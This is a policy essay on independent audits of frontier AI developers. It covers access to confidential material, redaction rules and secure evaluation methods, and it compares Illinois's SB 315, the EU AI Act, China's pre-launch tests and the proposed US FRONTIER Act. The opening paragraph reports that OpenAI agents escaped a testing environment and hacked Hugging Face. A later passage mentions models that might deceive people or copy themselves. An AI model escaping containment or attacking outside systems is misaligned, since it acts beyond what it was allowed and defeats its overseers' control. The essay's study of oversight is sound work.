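A well-documented investigation from the summer of 2026 fell short of AAL-1 in important respects. OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, work at its offices for a total of six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the parties had agreed on seven questions in advance, the researchers could not query the main model, and OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't public. In *Brief independent investigation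 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers state that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. That statement is valuable because readers could not otherwise have judged what the redactions concealed. Still, OpenAI had set the terms, and nobody outside the company had the power to demand better ones.

### The right to see and the duty to keep quiet

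A law can give auditors access to confidential material while limiting what they do with it. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, now titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), requires that the annual auditor get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the law. The developer may require auditors to read the material on its premises, forbid them to take notes, make copies or remove anything, and bind them to confidentiality.

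Companies already use similar rules when they negotiate a merger. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean rooms", isolated places where reviewers study sensitive files, and "clean teams", people who may read a rival's secrets because they take no part in decisions where those secrets would be useful. Charnock and colleagues add staff escorts, accounts that expire automatically and a log of every file an auditor opens. These precautions let a company show a document to an outsider without losing control of it.

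The federal counterpart is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It has two access clauses, one for the annual compliance audit of large developers and the other for the adequacy assessments that independent verification organizations (IVOs) would make of the very largest developers.

The federal bill's clause on compliance audits copies the Illinois restrictions almost word for word, but it requires timely access to records, personnel and systems as well as materials. An auditor who wanted to interview Marlow's head of safety, or to rerun a test on the model itself, would have an express right to do so under the bill. In Illinois, the auditor would have to argue that a person or a running model counts as "materials".

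An IVO would have the same broad access, on request, with stronger protection against obstruction:

| | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| What the company may impose | Security protocols, including on-site review and limits on notes and copying | Reasonable security protocols and confidentiality requirements, "narrowly tailored" to their purpose |
| Purposes that justify them | Trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security, public safety | Trade secrets and confidential business information |
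| Must the report describe limits on access? | Not expressly | Yes, if they are material |

Suppose a company lets reviewers read 10,000 pages of test logs only on a single screen, over two days, without taking notes. A compliance auditor could object that this isn't reasonable access, and would have to describe in the report the kind of information reviewed. But the clause doesn't require the company to choose the least restrictive protection. An IVO, by contrast, could demand that the company justify each restriction. If significant restrictions remained, the IVO would have to disclose them, and readers would learn that a finding of no problems covered only the pages the reviewers had managed to read.

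The duty to report limits is probably the more useful of the two protections, because an auditor can report a restriction on access the day they find it, while lawyers could argue for months about whether it is narrowly tailored. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

### Who may black out the report

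In all three cases the developer prepares and publishes the public version of the report. It can redact material on broadly the same grounds already mentioned for Illinois, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The arrangements differ in who can read the redacted material.

| | Illinois compliance audit | Federal compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials receive | The redacted report | The under secretary of commerce for AI security gets an unredacted copy; the attorney general gets the redacted one | The under secretary gets the full report directly from the IVO; the attorney general can request it, with supporting material |
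| How officials can contest a redaction | No special procedure | No special procedure | The under secretary reviews it within 30 days and may read the original in private |

The Illinois act thus lets the audited company decide, at least at first, which criticisms state officials may read. The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as a frontier model remains in deployment, plus five years. An unjustified redaction would break the law, but an official who can't see the text will have difficulty recognising one. The act exempts unredacted audit reports from the state's freedom of information law when officials hold them, so its drafters may have expected the attorney general to obtain one in some other way, such as during a lawsuit.

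The FRONTIER Act is stricter about IVO assessments because the under secretary receives the original before the developer has changed it, while the public sees a redacted version. Only the under secretary, the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general may request a review of a redaction. An IVO that thinks the public version is misleading cannot request a review, although it may refer violations of the assessment rules to the attorney general.

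### Examining secrets without holding them

On-site review still requires the company to trust the people in the room. Several technical methods reduce how much it has to trust them.

A company can give auditors what researchers call structured access, an interface for running white-box tests on the company's own computers. Auditors might request the activations for a certain prompt, or order a short round of extra training and test the resulting model, without being able to copy the weights. This is the simplest of these methods, but the company can see every test the auditors run and prepare its next model for those tests.

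Remote queries apply the same idea to data. An auditor might send the company a program that counts how many of 200 test questions appear in the training data, and get back only that number. If 140 appear, the model's high score on the test means very little, and the auditor has learned this without seeing the company's sources. The company has to vet each program, because a long series of innocent queries can reveal a secret piece by piece. An auditor who asked for the number of documents from every website in turn would end up with the list of sources that xAI went to court to protect.

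A secure enclave protects both sides' secrets. It is a sealed area of a chip that encrypts the data it processes, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The company puts in its model, the auditor puts in the test questions, and only the agreed result comes out. The chip also issues a signed statement of which program it ran. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested such a system, PySyft, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips. The trial used small systems that were not in commercial service, so it provides little evidence about the cost of examining a frontier model this way. Enclaves are also inconvenient because everyone involved has to be online at the same time, and both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer.

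Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip. The zero-knowledge proofs that Kroll and colleagues discussed for loan decisions can, in principle, show that a published test score came from a particular set of weights without revealing the weights, but they require a lot of computation. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, could prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes, which is fast for this technique. At that rate, a test with 10,000 questions would keep one machine busy for more than three months, and frontier models are far larger. An auditor would still have to judge whether the test was any good.

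For now, these methods suit narrow questions with a numerical answer. They can't replace an interview or help an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for.

### Auditors who know several companies' secrets

Auditors who later work for a competitor will still remember what they learned, and neither contracts nor enclaves can prevent that. The Illinois audit clause forbids auditor and client from having a financial interest in each other, but it has no rule on auditors working for the client's rivals.

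In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. A letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton responded with a list of conditions, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies privately sought significant control over publication. They feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to competitors.

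The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator placed at one company from working at another at the same time. Observers could learn what the evaluators suspect, though, and staff may speak less freely in front of them. The ban would further strain a small pool of experts and make it harder for auditors to compare a company's practices with those of its rivals, which an adequacy assessment requires. It also wouldn't stop evaluators from changing clients after the job ended. Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that different auditors see different parts of the company. No single person could then leak everything, but auditors would be more likely to miss a danger that arises from the combination of two parts.

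Reuters reports that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, and that this has led to arguments and redactions. If a new training method made a model both more capable and more deceptive, an auditor could not report this honestly without describing the method at least in outline. A confidential version for the government would let officials act on the finding, but customers and independent researchers would have to rely on the auditor's conclusion without being able to check the reasons for it.

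## What do laws already require?

Illinois gives auditors a right to read a frontier developer's unredacted files, but the developer may release a model before any auditor has read them. Other laws also don't require an independent audit before release. The European Union will require an outside body's approval before some biometric systems and some products that contain AI can be sold, but not until December 2027 at the earliest. China already requires tests before a chatbot opens to the public, but the company may run them itself, and government officials review the results.

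### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require large AI developers to hire outside auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), although New York City already requires bias audits of hiring software. The requirement applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year. A company that meets both thresholds later has 90 days before the audit requirement begins.

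The framework must address "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The Illinois audit would therefore not cover a chatbot that discriminated against thousands of job applicants.

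The auditor checks compliance only with Section 10 of the act, although law firms' summaries tend to describe the audit as covering the whole act. Section 10 contains the rules on the framework, the reports that accompany each release, and false statements about risk. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in another section, so an auditor who found an unreported incident would have to treat it as a failure only if the company had also broken a promise in its framework.

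This is a compliance audit, and *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls it relatively modest for that reason. The article points out that several companies' frameworks contain phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor could never find them to have broken. Illinois does set a minimum by requiring the framework to address ten topics, including cybersecurity and the risks of internal use. The imaginary company Marlow, whose framework had no rule for internal use, would fail an Illinois audit on that point. It could pass the next year by adding a weak rule, since the act requires a company to describe its approach to each topic but doesn't set a standard for that approach.

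The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. The state does not license auditors, and it requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", few of which exist yet for frontier AI. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, because traditional auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The act bans financial ties between the auditor and the developer, as well as fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can rehire it indefinitely, so an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

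The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether named senior staff have been given real authority over compliance. The auditors must list everyone who took part, disclose conflicts of interest and explain their methods, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The developer has 30 days from receiving it to publish the redacted version with a summary, but the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

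Only the attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. It is also about the starting price that Brundage and colleagues gave for a moderate-assurance audit, so a company considering only cost might prefer to pay the first fine. But the larger penalties for repeat violations and the embarrassment of a public lawsuit make that a poor long-term plan.

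None of this delays a release. By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its own risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. It could lawfully report that none did, unless its framework had promised that they would. If Marlow were large enough to be covered, released a chatbot in February 2028 and hired its auditor that November, the auditor might report in spring 2029. The public could read the redacted version a month later, when Marlow might already have replaced the model.

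From 2027, Illinois will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the safety of its models.

### Audit clauses that California and New York dropped

Legislators had tried to require audits at least three times before Illinois succeeded. California's SB 1047 would have required developers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million, to hire an auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models without regard to where people used them, but he did not object specifically to the audits.

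Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their final report recommended third-party audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes the report as calling transparency and independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare". Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, included yearly audits starting in 2030 in its successor, SB 53. Legislators removed the audit requirement before Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. The law requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to hire an auditor.

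New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also lost its audit requirement. As introduced, the bill would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors to verify compliance, and to report every year to the attorney general. Accounts differ on how far the audit requirement got. MultiState places it in the bill as introduced, while the NYU Stern Center writes that the state "initially passed" it and then quietly removed it after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence.

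Governor Kathy Hochul opened the final negotiations over New York's RAISE Act in late 2025 with a text that left out the audit clause. The text was almost identical to California's SB 53, which also doesn't require audits, and legislators accepted a rewrite on that model with a few stricter provisions, City & State New York (2025) reported. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026, and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

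Illinois used much of the same model but kept the audit requirement. Varona (2026) reported in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* that the state's House of Representatives passed the bill unanimously on 27 May 2026. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois enacted it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers.

Support from OpenAI and Anthropic probably helped the Illinois bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, even though that bill's audit clause was much like the one OpenAI later accepted in Illinois. Both required an assessment of internal controls and the lead auditor's signature. The rest of SB 1047 was far more demanding. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whereas Illinois leaves the decision to release with the company. This suggests that the yearly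 compliance audit was never the largest developers' main worry.

### European approval before sale

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates many systems according to their use, regardless of model size. It classes certain uses as high-risk and sets requirements for them, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. In some cases an outside organisation, called a notified body, must do the check. National authorities must first approve the notified body's competence and independence.

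| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in seven other areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing, migration and the courts | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
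| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Under Article 43, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, a company may assess its own product if it ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps the police evaluate evidence. Officials can investigate these systems later, but no outsider has to approve them before release.

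According to the European Commission's *Article 43* summary, a provider of a biometric system that fully applies the official European standards may either assess itself or go to a notified body. If the standards are missing, or the provider follows them only in part, it has to use a notified body. The trade associations in Illinois argued that outside audits were premature because nobody had settled the standards. The European rule takes the opposite approach, requiring an outside assessment when the standards are missing.

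Products that contain AI are also subject to the laws for that type of product. Most medical devices that pose more than a low risk already need a notified body's certificate, and the AI requirements will become part of that assessment. Some other product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows official standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, confirms that a manufacturer keeps this option when it adds a high-risk AI component, provided it also applies standards that cover all the AI requirements. The amendment takes machinery out of this scheme and leaves it to the EU's separate law on machines, which will receive matching safety rules.

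According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body assessing a biometric system examines the provider's procedures for designing, developing and testing AI, and the system's technical documentation. It can also examine the training data and run its own tests. If all other reasonable means fail, it can demand access to the trained model, including its weights. A provider that needs the body's certificate cannot lawfully sell the system without it. The body then carries out periodic audits, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

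This is the closest European equivalent to a mandatory external audit before release. It is more demanding than the Illinois audit because the body checks the system against legal requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and not just the company's own promises.

The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, which may therefore be tempted to please its client, as in Illinois. There are two exceptions. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system, a public authority takes the notified body's place. The second exception, added by the 2026 amendment, covers high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the act requires an outside assessment of such a system before sale, the European Commission's AI Office is responsible for it. The AI Office must delegate the work to notified bodies, but they act on the Commission's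 behalf and can lose the job if they do it badly. The provider still pays them but is no longer their client.

These rules were originally due to begin in August 2026 for the sensitive uses and August 2027 for the products. The European Union postponed them because the standards were late and several countries had not set up the authorities and assessment systems they needed.

A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a type of system before the relevant date can also keep selling that type without certification, as long as the design stays substantially the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For sales to other customers, a provider that expects trouble with its assessment has a good reason to start selling early and avoid substantial design changes.

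### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

A general chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk categories because it has no single intended use. The AI Act instead places duties on the developer of the underlying model. These are heaviest for models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model and try to make it misbehave, but may use its own staff to do so.

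When experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, one of the most disputed questions was whether outsiders should also take part. The code is a set of detailed commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the act. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argued for compulsory outside assessment before release. They pointed out that the EU requires it for syringes and boilers, and that the largest online platforms undergo outside scrutiny every year. They added that a carmaker can usually insist on certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up that builds on a big company's model must accept the model as offered or go without, and would benefit from an independent assessment that it could never obtain by bargaining. Because assessors are scarce, they proposed exempting any developer that could not find a qualified one within four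 weeks.

The final Code, published in July 2025, came close to this proposal. Its signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test each model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves, with two exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already gone through the process. It is also excused if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

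The first exception makes sense for a small update, since repeating every test for a minor change would waste the time of scarce experts. But the company makes the comparison itself, at least initially, and an outsider might have found differences that it overlooks. The AI Office can challenge the company's reasoning, because signatories must send the Office a report on each model that includes the available results of outside evaluations or explains why there were none.

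Under the Code, this work is part of the assessment that a company must complete before it puts a model on the European market. In this respect the Code goes further than Illinois. However, the evaluators supply test results, and the company still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not need approval for the model from the evaluators or the AI Office. The work is therefore compulsory model evaluation by outsiders rather than an audit.

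It is also compulsory only for companies that sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the act, but can try to show its compliance in another way. The 2026 amendment describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and states that following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The delays for high-risk systems did not change either date.

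### When European officials may demand source code

Under Article 74(13) of the EU's AI Act, an authority that supervises a high-risk system can obtain its source code only if it gives reasons for the request and meets two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must have exhausted the tests and audits it could do with the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Officials must keep what they see confidential.

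If an authority suspected that a lender's scoring program treated older applicants unfairly, it would begin with the documentation, then ask for data and test the program with invented applicants. If the results differed from the provider's description and nobody could explain why, it could demand the code. This order suits modern AI because officials would often learn less from the code than from the tests. It also limits how many officials hold a company's secrets.

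Article 92 separately allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents it has received are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office further powers over systems that a company builds on its own model. Office officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to explain how a system works, and the Office may appoint independent auditors to help.

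These powers are stronger than an Illinois auditor's, but no company has to pass such an examination before release. An authority has to decide to use the powers, and it needs staff who can understand what they find. The amendment therefore calls for the AI Office to receive enough permanent technical experts.

### China's tests before public launch

China checks chatbots before the public can use them. Under Article 17 of its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. It doesn't cover models that aren't offered to the public in mainland China, such as those a company uses only internally.

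In China, the provider may conduct the assessment itself or hire a third party. If it conducts its own, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment sign the report. The provider files the report with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, along with documents such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Officials test the service with their own questions before the national regulator completes the filing. A company that builds its product on a model that has already passed can usually register through a simpler procedure.

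In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document, TC260-003, with numerical targets for the assessment. It became the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The main tests in the 2024 document are these:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
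| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. It also limits censorship somewhat, because the questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and culture.

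The document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group concerns "core socialist values" and includes threats to state power and national unity, as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The document also urges providers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these.

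The Chinese tests measure how often a model produces forbidden content, and a chatbot could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still meet the 90 per cent pass mark. This may be tolerable if the failures are rude or biased remarks, but a single answer with reliable instructions for a biological weapon could be a disaster. Such a pass mark would be of little use for the frontier laws in the United States, which are concerned with rare events that cause enormous harm.

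The Chinese process is closer to a licensing inspection than to an independent audit. The company can write its own report, and the officials who check it are independent of the company but not of the government whose political rules they enforce. The regulator publishes the names of the services that have completed the process but not the findings, so a customer cannot learn how narrowly a chatbot passed or which questions it failed. The process does show that a government can check many services before launch, since 302 had completed the filing by the end of 2024. But checking that many against a fixed list of questions is much easier than investigating what a single frontier model might be able to do.

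## What would the bills before Congress and the states add?

No federal law requires an American AI company to let outsiders examine its models. The bills that would change this differ on whether the examiners should be private auditors, private bodies licensed by the government, or government officials, and on whether a bad result could keep a model off the market. The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of them, relies on private examiners and lets companies release models without waiting for a report, but it gives the commerce secretary an emergency power to intervene.

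### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would back a bill overriding state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated her to support such a bill.

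The draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing this, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. A safety group complained that the draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

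Obernolte introduced the much shorter FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees, according to King, a supporter of the bill and research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation.

The bill omits two useful parts of the draft. One is protection for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, points out that an employee could still report an incident to the government in confidence, but the bill would not stop the company from firing that employee. The loss would also affect auditors, who depend on staff willing to tell them what is missing from the records.

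The other was money. The draft authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and gave it a role in overseeing private examiners. The FRONTIER Act gives that oversight to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security and provides no comparable budget. A second LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office".

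### The two private audits

In much the same words as the Illinois act, the bill would require large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with their own safety frameworks. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the under secretary would have to set minimum federal requirements for these frameworks, which could stop a company from passing its audit by promising very little. But the auditor would not have to check the framework against those requirements, so officials would have to do so.

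The penalties would be much heavier than in Illinois, where a first violation carries a penalty of at most $1 million. A developer could owe up to $1 million for each violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a company that went 100 days without hiring an auditor could owe $100 million.

The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would assess their safeguards for both internal use and release, and report at least every six months. If new capabilities or changes to a model invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

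To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended a good enough remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems. Lawsuits would pose little risk to them, because victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

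However, each developer would choose its own IVO. King expects competition to improve the work, because no developer wants an examiner that is known to be slow or incompetent, or that charges more than its rivals. But a developer may also prefer a lenient examiner, and competition on speed and price would not stop it from choosing one. The threat of losing its licence is supposed to keep an IVO from being lenient, but an under secretary may hesitate to revoke one when only two or three IVOs exist and their clients have no alternative.

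Suppose the imaginary company Marlow grew large enough to need an IVO, and the IVO's report objected that Marlow's framework still had no rule for internal use. Marlow would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the IVO's recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to give Marlow its opinion of that response. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Marlow would have to send the under secretary that opinion and a summary of the IVO's main findings. Marlow could answer that it intended to change nothing. The bill penalises a company that fails to respond or misleads officials, but it does not itself require the company to follow the IVO's advice. The under secretary would write the rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

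The first IVO report could also take years to arrive. The largest developers would have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the under secretary licensed the first one that could take a client. If nobody qualified for a licence, developers would never have to hire one. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the first licence followed a year later, a developer could wait until January 2029 to hire its IVO and might not receive a report until that July.

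### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

An IVO would have to judge whether a company's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, safeguards meet this standard if they are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as Illinois does, with the same thresholds for casualties and property damage.

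An invented example shows what this involves. Marlow has a new model that should bring society $20 billion of benefits a year. Its IVO is worried about one danger, that the model will help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the epidemic would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm per year is then

*expected harm = p × (1 − s) × $10 trillion*

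where *p* is the yearly chance of such an epidemic if the model had no safeguards, and *s* is the share of that chance that the safeguards remove. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the remaining chance, *p* × (1 − *s*), stays below 0.2 per cent a year, or 1 in 500.

| Chance without safeguards (*p*) | Share removed (*s*) | Chance that remains | Expected harm per year | Do $20 billion of benefits outweigh it? |
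|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | $10 billion | Yes |
| 1% | 70% | 0.3% | $30 billion | No |
| 3% | 90% | 0.3% | $30 billion | No |
| 3% | 95% | 0.15% | $15 billion | Yes |

The IVO could get some evidence about *s* by hiring skilled attackers and counting how often they beat the safeguards. Estimating *p* would be much harder, because it depends on how many people want to start an epidemic, what equipment they have and where they would otherwise fail. Nobody has past cases to calculate *p* from, yet whether it is 1 or 3 per cent decides the result in this example. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure even what their designers intend.

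The benefits are uncertain too. If Marlow's customers could get nearly the same help from a rival's chatbot, the new model might add only $1 billion of benefits, and it would fail in all four rows. The bill doesn't specify whether an IVO should count the total benefits or only the additional ones. When counting risks, the IVO may ignore dangerous information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, unless the only other source is another company's AI model.

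This standard also allows a more valuable model to be more dangerous. If Marlow's model brought $200 billion of benefits a year, then by the same arithmetic a 2 per cent annual chance of a million deaths would be acceptable, or about 18 per cent over a decade. The standard counts every anticipated benefit but only catastrophic harms, so thousands of separate frauds that cost the public billions would not count against the model.

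An IVO would not have to use this formula. It could give extra weight to catastrophes, or avoid a single number and ask whether Marlow's safeguards match the best in the industry. The bill lets each IVO choose a method in its plan, subject to the under secretary's approval. King considers this flexibility the bill's greatest virtue, since technical rules written into a statute would soon be out of date. But two IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and Marlow could hire the one whose assumptions suited it. The under secretary could reduce this problem by setting common assumptions, for example on the value of a life and on whose benefits count.

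### From an alarming finding to an emergency order

If an IVO concludes that a model fails this standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and may also do so without a referral. The procedure has several deadlines:

| Step | Time limit |
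|---|---|
| IVO refers the danger to the secretary | 72 hours after reaching its conclusion |
| Secretary issues a provisional order | None |
| Developer requests a hearing | 10 days after receiving the order |
| Secretary decides the developer's case | 30 days after the request |
| Provisional order expires | 45 days after the developer receives it, at the latest |
| Final order expires | 90 days, renewable after a new finding |

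An order might stop Marlow's model only from answering questions about viruses until the company installs a better filter, while customers continue to use the model for everything else. A company that disobeys could owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeys wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, the developer could challenge the provisional order in court only by arguing that the law itself is unconstitutional. A federal court in Washington could review the final order but could set it aside only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

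The scope of this power depends on an ambiguous definition. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A broad reading would let the secretary suspend any model that carries such a chance today. If the courts instead required the disaster itself to be close, a model could fail the benefit test by a wide margin and stay on the market because nobody could show that a catastrophe was near.

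The secretary might also hear of a new model too late to prevent its release. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model, but could do so on the day of release. Large developers would also send the under secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, which might give some earlier warning.

The FRONTIER Act would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. *Check Before Launch*, a paper by the think tank Third Way that argues for mandatory vetting, shows why a fixed procedure matters. The Trump administration restricted exports of an Anthropic model, later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision, and treated an OpenAI model with similar capabilities very differently. Third Way asks whether officials were punishing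 Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Under the bill, the secretary would have to give written reasons, send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders. But the secretary is a political appointee who could act without the under secretary's agreement, so the procedure would make favouritism easier to detect but would not prevent it.

### Officials who test before release

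Other proposals would involve the government before a model is released. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could not release such a model without taking part, and would have to give officials the model's code, training data and weights on request. The penalty for refusing would be at least $1 million a day.

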